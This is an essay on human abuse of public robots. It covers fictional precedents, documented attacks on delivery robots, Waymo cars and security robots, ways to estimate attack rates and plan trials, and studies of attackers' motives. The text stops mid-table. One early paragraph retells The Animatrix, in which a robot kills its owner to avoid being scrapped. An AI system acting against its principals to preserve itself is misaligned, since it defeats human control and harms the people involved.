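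In Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), people who feel threatened by androids cheer as showmen tear them apart at a public show called the Flesh Fair. The first victim we see has black features and the voice of the comedian Chris Rock, and another caged robot mutters that history is repeating itself, according to Christianity Today's *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence*. When it is the turn of David, a robot built to look like a boy, the ringmaster, Lord Johnson-Johnson, tells the crowd that scientists plan to replace God's children with machines. He calls robots "iron", a fictional insult similar to "clanker".

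But David looks and acts so much like a real boy that the crowd refuses to hurt him. The reviewer compares the scene with Spielberg's films about the Holocaust and the slave trade. Mind Matters' *AI* (2026) puts more weight on the crowd's defiance of "the powers that be". Johnson-Johnson presents the robots as a hated race and a weapon of the elite, so both readings fit.

In *The Second Renaissance*, a two-part animated film from *The Animatrix* (2003), a robot servant called B1-66ER overhears its owner planning to scrap it, and kills him. At its trial, it testifies that it did not want to die. According to the fan-run Matrix Wiki, the court condemns it, and the authorities decide to destroy the rest of its kind. In another scene, a gang of men throws around a woman who turns out to be a robot.

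The director, Mahiro Maeda, borrows openly from American history. The blog Cyberpunkism (2014) notes that the name B1-66ER spells "Bigger", after Bigger Thomas, the poor young Black man who kills a rich white woman in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*. The machines also stage a protest called the "million machine march". The blogger reads this as a general claim by Maeda that systematic persecution of a minority leads to violence.

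### Why stories make weak forecasts

Many of these authors used robots to represent groups of people. If Maeda modeled the persecution of robots on the persecution of Black Americans, his film can't serve as evidence that people will treat robots as they treated Black Americans, because he put the resemblance there himself. The same goes for Spielberg's caged robot, whose line about history works because the audience is thinking of human victims.

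Writers also need conflict. Asimov recalled in a later introduction to *The Caves of Steel* that he had doubted whether he could write a whole novel about robots. His editor, Horace Gold, suggested an overcrowded world in which robots were taking human jobs. Asimov found this "too depressing", so Gold proposed a murder mystery in which a detective would lose his job to his robot partner if he failed to solve the case, an idea that Asimov wrote "struck fire". The threat of replacement entered the novel because it made a good plot. Gold would have had trouble selling a serial about a city where people and robots got along, though that might have been a better forecast.

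Agreement between stories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because writers read each other and their stories may not be independent guesses. Asimov, for example, thought that *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* had set the pattern for the many robot stories of the 1920s and 1930s in which the machines turned on their creators.

Where the stories do differ, a reader can find support for almost any forecast. The Flesh Fair crowd spares the most humanlike robot, which suggests that a human face is a good defence. But in "The Bicentennial Man", Andrew's new clothes don't protect him from the bullies, and Ryland argues that humanlike qualities can make a robot a target. Researchers can settle that disagreement with experiments, but not with novels.

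Fiction can still suggest hypotheses. Čapek imagined workers smashing robots a century before delivery robots reached Philadelphia, and he saw that owners might want machines to feel pain for commercial reasons. But he also imagined robots exterminating humanity within a few decades, so anyone who uses his predictions as evidence has to include the wrong ones.

### How a story can give attackers a part to play

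A story can change what people do even when it is a poor forecast. The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, a man who probably never existed. In the historian Adrian Randall's version, an apprentice knitter was criticised for working too loosely and told to "square his needles", which meant adjusting his frame. He took the order literally and flattened the works with a hammer.

Steven Jones, a scholar quoted in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, called Ludd "a collective popular invention". Workers called him a general and a king and said he lived in Sherwood Forest, like Robin Hood. They also signed his name to threatening letters. In one, the writers threatened to shoot farmers on their way home from market if the farmers didn't sell grain at a reasonable price.

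The legend of Ned Ludd gave frightened, hungry men a heroic role. A knitter who smashed a frame at night could think of himself as one of General Ludd's soldiers, and the shared name made scattered gangs look like an army. The legend helped people organise their anger, but there's little reason to think it created that anger, since wages were already low before the legend spread.

Films could do something similar for people who attack robots. Someone who kicks over a delivery robot on camera might imagine himself as a rebel early in a machine takeover, and viewers who know the same films would understand the joke. This is a guess, which researchers could test by asking attackers what they had in mind or by checking whether attacks rise after a popular film about evil robots. Stories also offer other roles, such as the people at the Flesh Fair who refuse to hurt David and show an audience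 how to stop an attack.

### A test for precedents

A precedent is a useful guide to attacks on robots if the people in it had the same motive as today's attackers, they attacked the same kind of target, and whatever ended the attacks then could also end them now.

Suppose a courier wrecks a delivery robot after the company cuts couriers' pay. The Luddites are a good precedent, because they too broke an employer's equipment in a dispute over wages, and a better pay deal might settle the matter. They are a bad precedent for a teenager who kicks over the same robot for fun, because no wage agreement will make the teenager stop.

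Racist violence is a weaker comparison for attacks on robots. Fear of a rival may be part of the motive for both, but the targets differ as long as robots feel nothing. Human victims fought for equal rights as a remedy, which would not help a machine that has no interests to protect. If engineers ever build a robot that can suffer, the comparison will become much stronger.

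## Which robots have been attacked, and how to estimate the rate

People have been attacking robots in public places for more than ten years, so there is now direct evidence in addition to the Luddites and the novels. Most of it comes from news stories, in which the attacker's motive is often unclear. Estimating a rate also requires counting the trips on which nothing happened, and these rarely appear in the news.

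### From hitchBOT to the Sacramento video

The best-known case is hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot from Canada. It travelled only when strangers gave it a lift, so it wasn't strictly a mobile robot. It had toured Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before setting off across the United States in 2015. Two weeks later it reached Philadelphia, where somebody tore off its head and arms and left it near Elfreth's Alley, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026). The motive is unknown.

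The motive is clearer in San Francisco, where an animal shelter used a Knightscope K5, a wheeled security robot, to patrol the streets outside in 2017. Homeless people nearby accused the robot of harassment. People reportedly threw a tarp over it, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The shelter gave up the robot after repeated vandalism, as The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* recounts.

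In the same year, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began testing in Chandler, Arizona. Over the next two years, people attacked its cars there at least two dozen times. They threw rocks, tried to run the cars off the road and threatened the people inside. With that many incidents, the attackers probably didn't all have the same motive.

Another K5 patrolled a car park opposite the city hall in Hayward, California, every day for ten months, filming and reading number plates. Local people had complained that the car park was dangerous. On the night of 3 August 2019, according to an account that Oravec quotes, a stranger knocked the robot down and kicked it repeatedly, seriously damaging it. The account doesn't include a motive.

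Delivery robots were mistreated on and around university campuses before they reached many city centres. In Berkeley, a substitute teacher stole a Kiwibot, a robot the size of a picnic basket, and the company's chief executive had to meet with teenage skateboarders who kept harassing the machines. Chua writes that two University of Tennessee students reportedly faced felony vandalism charges in 2022 after allegedly throwing a campus robot to the ground.

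In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles over immigration raids, people set fire to five Waymo cars. Fortune (2025) reported that others in the city vandalised dumpsters and that the police posted videos of people looting a store.

Some attackers have targeted occupied cars. On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco and smashed it with a passenger inside. The car reportedly stayed where it was after one of the men grabbed the bumper (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1599*). In July, a shirtless man fought a Waymo in East Hollywood, and the video went viral. *Shirtless Man Starts Butlerian Jihad Against Waymo In East Hollywood* (Gach, 2026) jokingly compares him to the rebels against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, but the comparison isn't evidence of what he was thinking.

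Delivery robots took most of the publicised abuse in 2026. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and pounded a robot, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views. The caption gives a motive, but the men were filming for an audience and may have cared more about the views.

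Somebody spray-painted "off our streets" on two Starship robots in Sheffield, England, and the company reported it to the police, according to Wilkins in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*.

### Kinds of attack

Oravec sorts attacks on robots into eight types. The examples below are hers or come from the recent news.

| Type | What the attacker does | Example |
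|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Breaks the robot, or deprives it of something it needs to run | Two men in Leeds threw a delivery robot into a bush, Wilkins reports |
| Interference with sensors or decisions | Impairs what the robot can detect or work out, often with little visible damage | Sauce on the San Francisco K5's sensors |
| Defacement | Marks the robot in a way that looks like humiliation | Somebody smeared a Los Angeles delivery robot with faeces |
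| Verbal abuse | Insults the robot, often in sexual or racial terms | A man in Los Angeles told a robot "You suck" and kicked it |
| Neglect | Deliberately withholds attention that the robot needs | Workers leave a robot without the supervision it relies on |
| Tricking | Confuses the robot or exploits the way it behaves | People lure a delivery robot into dangerous traffic |
| Hacking | Breaks into the robot's software, sometimes to change what it does later | None of the incidents above |
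| Staging for video | Attacks, or appears to attack, for an online audience | The Sacramento video |

These types overlap. The man in Los Angeles committed two types within seconds, and the Sacramento video combines physical damage with staging, which describes the purpose of an attack rather than what happens to the robot. A company that added up the rows would count some attacks twice. It would do better to log each incident once, with separate entries for the act, the damage and any known motive.

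The news is also a poor guide to how common each type is, because a toppled robot makes a better video than a neglected one. Oravec notes that people often fail to detect neglect until it has done considerable damage, and that a security breach may not be visible immediately. She quotes a researcher who heard of British workers standing in robots' way, committing "minor acts of sabotage" and "not playing along with them". Such behavior is unlikely to go viral, but it might cost a warehouse more than kicking does.

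### Are some attacks political?

Robotics researchers mostly treat robot vandalism as senseless or immoral, and try to prevent it by redesigning the robot or educating the public. *Robot Vandalism* (2026), a conference paper that draws on sociological theories of vandalism, argues that some attacks are ideological or political, meaning that the attacker may be expressing a position or pursuing a goal in a wider struggle over public space and power. The paper applies this idea to the San Francisco K5, the burned Waymo cars and hitchBOT.

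A political attack should involve a public grievance that explains why the attacker chose that target. The attacks on the K5 clearly meet this test. People near the shelter objected to what this particular robot was doing on a street they used, and covering its sensors interfered with that activity. The shelter then withdrew the robot, so the attacks may have worked. Arguments about who may use a pavement are a large part of politics in any city, so the attacks can count as political even if the attackers were acting in their own interest.

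The Los Angeles fires are harder to judge. The cars were burned during a protest against immigration raids, and Waymo had no part in the raids. Some protesters may have seen the cars as symbols of the technology industry, or as cameras whose footage could reach the police. Others may have burned them because they were within reach and had no driver to object. The vandalised dumpsters slightly favour the second explanation, since few people would attack a dumpster for political reasons. It would help to know whether the crowd passed ordinary parked cars to get to the Waymos.

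The argument is weakest for hitchBOT, which had not taken anyone's job or patrolled a street. Other people gave the attack a political meaning later. When delivery robots arrived in Philadelphia in 2026, a Reddit user treated the attack as an act of resistance, regardless of the attacker's motive, writing, "Be the hitchbot attacker you want to see in the world."

Political context alone is weak evidence that an attack like the one on hitchBOT was political, because every city has political conflicts. Calling such an attack senseless is also a guess when the motive is unknown. The slogan in Sheffield and Carolyn Marvin's public explanation of why she blocks robots are better evidence, because they show what the people themselves wanted to say. The paper's modest claim that *some* attacks are political therefore holds up, mainly because of the K5 evidence.

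This affects how designers respond to attacks and how they forecast them. A tougher K5 would not have addressed the complaint of harassment. Political attacks also tend to come in bursts, and five cars burned at one protest pose a different risk from five kicks spread over a year, even if the yearly totals match.

### What the companies report

The attack rate is the number of attacks divided by exposure, such as attacks per 1,000 trips. Few companies publish both numbers. The clearest figures come from Kiwibot, whose chief executive, Felipe Chávez, told The Bold Italic that about 1,600 of its 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley had involved reported vandalism. That is about 20 per 1,000 deliveries.

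Most of those incidents must have been minor. Wilkins puts the cost of a Kiwibot at $2,500. If every incident had destroyed a robot, the company would have lost $4 million, or $50 per delivery, and could hardly have stayed in business.

Serve Robotics has given several figures, which measure different things. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Semafor that problems such as kicking, riding and defacement arose in less than 1 per cent of 100,000 trips. He also said that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries were incomplete, according to Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026). That count includes robots that fell over or had infrastructure problems, as well as those that people interfered with. In its results for 2025, Serve Robotics (2026) reported a completion rate of 99.8 per cent, which implies about 20 failures in 10,000. That is compatible with Kashani's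 count of 11, which is so small that the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 20 per 10,000.

Even if people had caused all 11 failures, attacks would have stopped only about 1 delivery in 900. But a kicked robot may still deliver the food. If the abuse rate was close to Kashani's 1 per cent ceiling, roughly nine out of ten abused robots finished the trip. At a much lower rate, these figures are weak evidence of how well the robots withstand abuse.

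Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Business Insider that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and that interference was too rare for the company to track as a major metric. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports that the total had passed ten million by April 2026, with a fleet of more than 3,000 robots. The theft record is impressive, but it can't be used to estimate how often people kick the robots. Lempert's *People Are Kicking Food Delivery Robots* (2018) quotes Heinla's remark, made years earlier, that some people kicked the robot "a little bit" and that it "just drives on", so the company may not count kicks at all.

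Other companies offer reassurance without numbers. Coco's chief executive called abuse and vandalism "immaterial to the business". Avride, which makes the Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia, said the city had not seen "an exceptional level" of vandalism compared with others. Both companies know their repair bills better than outsiders do, but they also have reason to reassure investors and city councils. Kiwibot's figure is more believable, partly because it makes the company look bad.

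The difference between Kiwibot's 2 per cent and Serve's "less than 1 per cent" is not good evidence that people have become kinder to robots, because the two companies worked in different places and years and may have defined vandalism differently. In Philadelphia, for example, a group of schoolchildren surrounded a delivery robot, shouted "Clanker!" and stopped it from moving until a passer-by shooed them away. One company might log that as an attack and another as a delay.

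### Choosing a measure of exposure

Attacks can sensibly be counted per trip for delivery robots, but they should be counted per mile for cars and per hour on patrol for security robots. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026, including 67 million in Los Angeles. Five of its cars were burned there in 2025, which works out to one fire per 13 million miles. That rate is less precise than it looks because all five burned during the same protests, making them closer to one event than five.

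Dividing the two dozen attacks in Chandler by Waymo's 92 million miles in the Phoenix area also wouldn't give a valid rate for Chandler. Most of the cars in those early tests had a human behind the wheel, so the total excludes their miles.

A single attack is too little to estimate a robot's attack rate precisely. The Hayward K5 patrolled for ten months before the one serious attack on it that made the news. If attacks happen at random at a steady rate, a first attack after ten months is compatible with an average of anywhere from one every three months to one every thirty years, and the usual 95 per cent range is slightly wider. Such a wide range is of little help to an owner deciding whether to insure the robot.

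An attack rate averaged over the whole day can also hide the most dangerous hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the Uber Eats robot somebody kicked over in Philadelphia in March 2026 was out around midnight, although the service was supposed to stop at 10 p.m. A company that records attacks by hour and street might be able to avoid many of them by bringing the robots in earlier, which is cheaper than armour.

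### Why viral videos give no rate

To calculate a rate, you need a complete count of attacks and a count of trips, and viral videos provide neither. People share the most dramatic attacks and ignore thousands of uneventful deliveries. One clip can reach millions of viewers, but the Sacramento video still counts as only one attack, or at most a few.

The number of videos can also grow, giving people online the impression of a wave of violence, while the rate of attacks per trip stays the same. Serve's robots covered two Los Angeles neighbourhoods in 2023 and later spread to 40, with more than 500 robots in the city, according to the Miami Herald's *Los Angeles neighborhoods see influx of 500 delivery bots*. Suppose people attack a fleet's robots once per 1,000 trips. If the fleet grows from 1,000 trips a day to 20,000, attacks will rise from one a day to 20.

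Some videos can be unreliable evidence of hostility. Oravec warns that people may stage attacks or fake them by editing. A robot company sued the streamer IShowSpeed for damaging its "Rizzbot" during a livestream, according to Billy Penn (2026), and he might never have touched it without an audience. William Gude, a Los Angeles resident with nearly half a million TikTok followers, posts videos of himself swearing at delivery robots. He told Business Insider that he does it mostly in good fun, and in some videos he sets fallen robots back on their wheels.

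Captions and comments are no better as evidence of motive. When a video of people looting Serve robots spread online, one commenter wrote that they were doing gig workers "a favour", Chua reports, but the looters may just have wanted the food.

Videos are still useful for showing what attackers do, which a designer can try to reproduce in the laboratory. A single genuine video of someone trying to throw a robot off a bridge proves that this can happen, but not that it happens often.

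### How many trips a trial needs

Suppose a company tries out a new robot and nobody attacks it in 300 trips. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the company can rule out only attack rates above about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, each trip would have a 99 per cent chance of passing without an attack, and the chance of 300 such trips in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent.

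If a trial has no attacks, dividing 3 by the number of trips gives an approximate upper limit on the attack rate. The limit is 1 per cent after 300 trips and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Three hundred trips without an attack would be good evidence that the new robot was doing better than Kiwibot's 2 per cent in Berkeley, but could not show that it was doing better than Serve's upper limit of 1 per cent. The same rule gives an upper limit of about one stolen robot per three million deliveries for Starship, which has made nine million.

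Comparing two designs takes far more trips, because chance affects both results. Suppose the old design is attacked on 1 per cent of trips and the new one on 0.5 per cent. In 500 trips each, the company would expect about five attacks on the old robot and two or three on the new one. Two identical robots could easily differ by that much by chance.

The standard formula for the number of trips per design is

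n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two attack rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference between two equally good designs at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size in question, which statisticians call its power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the answer is about 4,700 trips for each design, or 9,400 in all. The company would then expect about 47 attacks on the old design and 23 or 24 on the new one, a gap that luck alone would seldom produce.

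| Rate with the old design | Rate with the new design | Trips needed per design |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.75% | 21,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Testing a design takes more trips when attacks are rare or the improvement is small. If people attack a robot only once in 1,000 trips, a start-up with a dozen machines may never find out whether a new shell or friendlier face helps. It could instead count something more common, such as people deliberately blocking the robot. If that happens on 10 per cent of trips, 430 trips per design would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But a feature that discourages blocking might not discourage kicking.

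These calculations also assume that trips are independent, meaning that an attack on one trip doesn't make an attack on the next more likely. That wasn't true in Berkeley, where the skateboarders came back repeatedly. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required number of trips by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trips in a group, such as all the trips on one street in one day, and ρ measures how alike the trips in a group are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If each street gets one design for the day, with 50 trips per group and a ρ of only 0.02, the number of trips needed per design almost doubles, from 4,700 to about 9,300.

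### Novelty, copying and displacement

Even a large trial can mislead if it runs only in the first weeks after robots arrive in a city, because it would mostly measure how people treat something new. With 20 robots of each design making ten trips a day, 4,700 trips per design would take about 24 days, so the whole trial could fall within that period. In Philadelphia, videos of people sitting on the robots, defacing them and kicking one over all appeared within the first three weeks, according to Billy Penn. Avride's spokeswoman said the robots drew more attention there because they were completely new.

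A company can't assume that people will treat its robots better over time. Early in the pandemic people generally left delivery robots alone, but theft and vandalism followed, according to Jalopnik's *Stop Robbing The Little Delivery Robots*. Naomi Fitter, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Business Insider that people could come to dislike the robots as they see more of them, especially if the robots block kerb ramps or get in pedestrians' way. A company that introduces a new design a year after the old one could therefore mistake a change in public attitudes for an effect of the design. Running both designs at the same time avoids this mistake, and running them for several months shows whether any advantage lasts.

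Copycat attacks are harder to control. Oravec describes clusters of them, and notes that videos of people kicking a dog-like Boston Dynamics robot led others to make their own videos. If an attack on one of the test robots goes viral during a trial, imitators may seek out that model and raise its attack rate for reasons unrelated to its design. A careful company would decide in advance how to treat such a spike, and report the results both with and without it. Otherwise its managers will be tempted to exclude the spike only when it hurts the model they prefer.

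Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, told Billy Penn that a certain amount of vandalism happens whatever the target. He thinks many of the people who vandalise delivery robots would otherwise vandalise bus stops and street signs. If he is right, some attacks on robots don't add to the total amount of vandalism, and a robot that deters vandals may only lead them to attack other property.

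The same thing can happen between two robots in one trial. If people would normally attack each design 40 times, but a loud alarm on the new one drives half of its attackers to kick the old one instead, the new design is attacked 20 times and the old one 60 times. The alarm appears to cut attacks by two-thirds, although the total is still 80. To detect this, the company could put the designs in separate neighbourhoods, swap them halfway through, and ask the city whether damage to bus stops and signs rose during the trial.

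## Why people mistreat robots

Companies need to know why people attack their robots, because a feature that deters one attacker can encourage another. For example, a robot that squeals when kicked might make an adult feel ashamed but amuse a young child. Researchers have studied motives by interviewing attackers, asking volunteers to harm robots, and reading what people write to robots.

### Curiosity, fun and friends

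The most direct evidence comes from children who mistreated a robot in an Osaka shopping complex. Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, whose abuse had included physical contact. The researchers' list of such abuse, as quoted on Improbable Research, a website about odd science, includes kicking, punching and bending the joints of the robot's arms and head. Most said they were curious about how the robot would react or simply enjoyed mistreating it. Some mentioned pressure from friends.

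Most of these children saw the robot as humanlike. About half thought it could suffer, but the group was so small that the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. The researchers had no comparison group of children who had left the robot alone, so the interviews can't show whether seeing a robot as humanlike makes a child more or less likely to hit it. Children may also find it easier to say they were curious than to admit they wanted to hurt the robot when an adult has just seen them punch it.

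The robot's polite responses may have made blocking it more fun for the children. According to IEEE Spectrum, it politely asked anyone in its path to step aside, and went the other way if they refused, so a child who was curious about what it would do saw a reaction every time. The abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby, which fits the idea that they were partly showing off to each other.

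The same article describes a radio programme that asked children to hold upside down a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, which is a talking toy robot. The children knew that the Furby was a toy but still worried about hurting it. The comparison with the Osaka children is loose, because these were different children and an adult had set the task. Still, it suggests that young children can feel sorry for a machine, so an inability to do so probably doesn't explain the Osaka children's behaviour.

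Adults also touch robots out of curiosity. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a Furhat, a tabletop robot head with a projected face, that spent three days in a large British church surveying visitors and answering questions about the building. Many adults and children touched its face and head, and one person tried to roll the head, which could have damaged the motors. Other visitors tapped the microphone or picked it up, apparently because they took it for a button. Most of these people probably meant no harm, though a company might log all this as tampering. A label saying "microphone" might have stopped some of them.

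### Orders, rewards and the risk of punishment

Some people will hurt a robot because somebody tells them to. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. (The stranger was an actor, and the shocks were fake.) Twenty students and employees at a Dutch university taught a robot pairs of words, and raised the voltage by 15 volts each time it made a mistake. The robot shook its arms and said "Please, please stop." All 20 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Only 40 per cent of people went that far with a human in the version of Milgram's experiment that the study copied.

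Bartneck and Hu's result is old and was never strong. They compared their results with figures Milgram had published decades earlier, rather than testing a human victim themselves. Because every participant went up to the maximum shock, the experiment couldn't show how much further people might have gone. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people obey than that they want to hurt robots.

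Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, has since tested motives closer to those behind attacks on the street. Her 2025 dissertation on food delivery robots compares two kinds of violence. In instrumental violence, the attacker hurts the robot to gain something such as money, status or attention. In moral violence, the attacker thinks the robot deserves it for moving slowly, getting in the way or malfunctioning. Ouellette expected a malfunctioning robot to provoke more aggression, but she told Billy Penn that people were more willing to harm a robot for $100. She told Temple Now (2026), the university's news site, that people may say kicking a robot is wrong and "not who I am", then do it for the money.

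Ouellette's result depends on the amount offered. If it had been $1, or if the robot had run over people's toes, anger might have been the stronger motive. Nobody pays strangers $100 to kick delivery robots, but a video of an attack can bring attention and sometimes income. For the men who filmed the Sacramento attack, a large online audience could plausibly have been an incentive comparable to the $100.

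A low risk of punishment probably makes mistreatment easier, although none of these experiments isolates its effect. In Bartneck and Hu's laboratory, the robot's owner had given permission. In Osaka, there was usually no adult around to object. Serve Robotics calls the police only when there is danger, so people who vandalise its robots on the street have little to fear from the company. If people learn of that policy, they may take it as permission. An operator could test this by announcing in only some neighbourhoods that it reports all serious damage.

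### Does it help if people see a mind in the robot?

Bartneck and Hu's second experiment gave some early support to the idea that people will spare a robot if it seems to have a mind. Twenty-five design students each used a torch to guide a small crawling robot that moved towards light. Some got a "smart" robot that followed the beam well, and the others got a "stupid" one that veered to one side because the experimenters had turned down one of its light sensors. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot was not intelligent enough, however well it had done. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said that the robot must die before it could pass on its genes.

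The students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one. Several said they felt bad about killing it, and one called the task "inhumane". Bartneck and Hu took this as a sign that people hesitate to destroy something that seems "sort of alive". They cited an earlier experiment, in which people had to switch a robot off, as further evidence that a robot's intelligence affects how people treat it.

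The researchers acknowledge several flaws in the experiment. They noticed while running it that men and women were destroying the robots differently, and once they split the results by sex, some groups had only five people. They could not run more participants because no intact robots were left. Their camera recorded no sound for two-thirds of the students, so they could not measure how long the students hesitated or how much urging they needed. The women seemed to have less practice with a hammer. The smart robot may also have looked more expensive, which would make people more careful with it.

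The number of hits is also an ambiguous measure. A student who wanted to spare the robot might have killed it with one hard blow, while another might have tapped it nervously ten times. The smart robots were not significantly less damaged than the stupid ones. Bartneck and Hu call their results more an indication than solid proof.

Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, tested whether dehumanisation makes robots easier to mistreat, as it does people. Participants talked online with a virtual robot, and those who believed it was less capable of thinking and feeling replied more aggressively. How humanlike the robot was did not by itself predict abuse. Keijsers and Bartneck also tried to make some participants feel powerful, because in studies of people this feeling leads them to see less mind in others. It did not lead participants to see less mind in the robot, and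 those who felt powerful even abused the less humanlike robot less.

People who see little mind in a robot tend to be ruder to it, but this is only a correlation. The belief may make them feel free to insult the robot, or they may insult it first and then prefer to believe that it is mindless.

A follow-up with 217 people suggests that the link between seeing mind in a robot and treating it kindly can reverse. Participants judged a robot's guesses about the emotions on people's faces, and could cut its energy supply when it was wrong. Some were in a subordinate role and had to accept the answers they were given. In this group, people who saw more mind in the robot were kinder to it. The robot's energy was about 40 points higher, out of 100, at the top of the mind scale than at the bottom. But among subordinates who had first watched a video that ended with warnings about robots taking jobs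 and AI getting out of control, it was about 28 points lower at the top. People who chose the right answers themselves showed no such reversal.

It makes sense that a clever robot is more alarming to someone who has just heard that clever robots are dangerous. However, the people who saw the warnings didn't report feeling more threatened than the others, so it's unclear exactly what the video changed. Cutting a robot's energy in a laboratory is also very different from pushing it over in the street.

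In Ouellette's experiments, people were about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without them, so the blinking eyes on Uber Eats robots may not protect them. In an earlier summary of her work in *From Fiction to Friction*, Ouellette (2025) reports that people were more aggressive towards a robot when she framed it in a dehumanising way. Both findings can be true, because dehumanising a robot may invite abuse even if adding a face doesn't prevent it. Her former adviser, Donald Hantula, recommends leaving delivery robots as "rectangles on wheels".

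### Wanting to put a robot in its place

If people sometimes attack a robot because they see a mind in it, they may want to dominate or humiliate it. The evidence for this is weaker, but an incident with the church robot suggests it. The robot spoke English in a feminine voice, and Blair and colleagues had programmed it to end a conversation if visitors repeatedly asked about things other than the building. When it ended a conversation with a group whose questions had become more and more off-topic, one of them called it "a whore".

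A sexist insult treats the robot as a woman who has misbehaved rather than as a faulty machine. The visitor may have wanted to reassert control after a rebuff or to amuse friends, but a single remark in one researcher's field notes isn't enough to tell which. The visitor insulted the robot even though people usually behave respectfully in a church.

Another explanation, from the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, is that people ostracise a robot because it belongs to a different category from themselves. In a 2019 interview quoted in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, she called the robot "an out-group member". If she is right, an attacker only needs to see the robot as an outsider, even if they don't see much of a mind in it. This would also help explain why "clanker" caught on as an insult for machines as simple as a box on wheels.

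### Are robot abusers unpleasant to everyone?

Some people may mistreat robots because they are more abusive in general. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) compared 20 Twitter users who had tweeted abuse at Bina48 or Sophia, two humanlike robots with Twitter accounts, with 20 who had tweeted at them without abuse. It examined 50 of each user's other tweets, from just before and just after the one to the robot. The users who had abused a robot were abusive in 15 per cent of these tweets, against 3 per cent for the others.

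In a typical set of 50 tweets, that is seven or eight abusive ones compared with one or two. The gap is large, but the abusive group varied so much that some of its members must have been fairly polite the rest of the time. Strait and colleagues also point out that all the tweets came from around the same time, so they may reflect a bad mood rather than a bad character. Reading the same users' tweets from a year earlier would help separate the two.

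The definition of abuse was broad enough to include calling a robot stupid, which may just be a harsh review, along with racism, sexual remarks and threats. Typing an insult at Sophia also takes less effort and carries less risk than tipping over a delivery robot, so the same people may not do both. If a small, generally aggressive minority did cause most of the damage on the street, a friendlier robot would not deter them, and a company would do better to learn where and when they turn up.

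### Jobs, cameras and blocked pavements

Other people attack robots because they have a complaint. Some vandalism is political, as *Robot Vandalism* argues, but a person can also object to a robot for reasons that have little to do with politics, such as having to step into the road to get round it.

In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) studied what people make of a robot when nobody explains it. In autumn 2022, they put two rubbish bins on wheels in Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan, and hidden operators steered the bins by remote control. The researchers identified 274 interactions on video and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. Many people liked the bins and some hugged them, but people also wanted to know who had put them there and why.

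One man saw a robotic bin, swore, and followed it, pointing it out to passers-by and asking who was doing this. After a pedestrian said "I love them", he pulled the robot over and walked off. Bu and colleagues assume that he associated it with surveillance, which is reasonable because each bin had a 360-degree camera on top and 14 people raised privacy concerns in the interviews. He didn't mention the camera in the transcript, though the robot's motor drowned out much of what he said. It is clearer that he wanted to know who was responsible and that nobody could tell him.

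Others in the plaza worried that robots would make people lazy, get in the way of wheelchairs or leave people without jobs. The interviews probably understate such objections, because people who disliked the robots tended to walk away or refuse to talk.

To test whether fear of job losses makes people more willing to harm robots, Ouellette told some participants about robots replacing workers. This made no difference to how willing they were to harm the robot. The result counts against the popular idea that people kick delivery robots because the robots take work from couriers. But reading about job losses in an experiment is different from losing your own income, so the result applies better to a passing teenager than to a courier who has lost orders.

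Engineers can fix blocked pavements more easily than job losses. Philip Dames, who directs Temple's robotics laboratory, told Temple Now that robots tend to travel down the middle of a hallway because their sensors can detect both sides equally well from there. People expect them to keep to one side so that others can pass. Ouellette says that slow walkers and people looking at their phones used to cause the same frustration, and Hantula compares the delivery robots to Marty, a robot that has been getting in shoppers' way in Giant supermarkets for years. Her experiments suggest that this kind of annoyance motivates people less than a reward does, but making a robot easy to walk past still removes one reason to kick it.

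### Matching the design to the motive

Each motive calls for a different response. Most of the suggestions below are inferences from the studies, and few researchers have tried them on real attackers.

| Motive | What should help | What could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and play | A harmless way to get a response, such as a wave that the robot answers, and a dull response to blocking | A dramatic reaction that makes people want to see it again |
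| Peer pressure | Routes that pass adults or staff, especially when schools close | A reaction that makes the group laugh |
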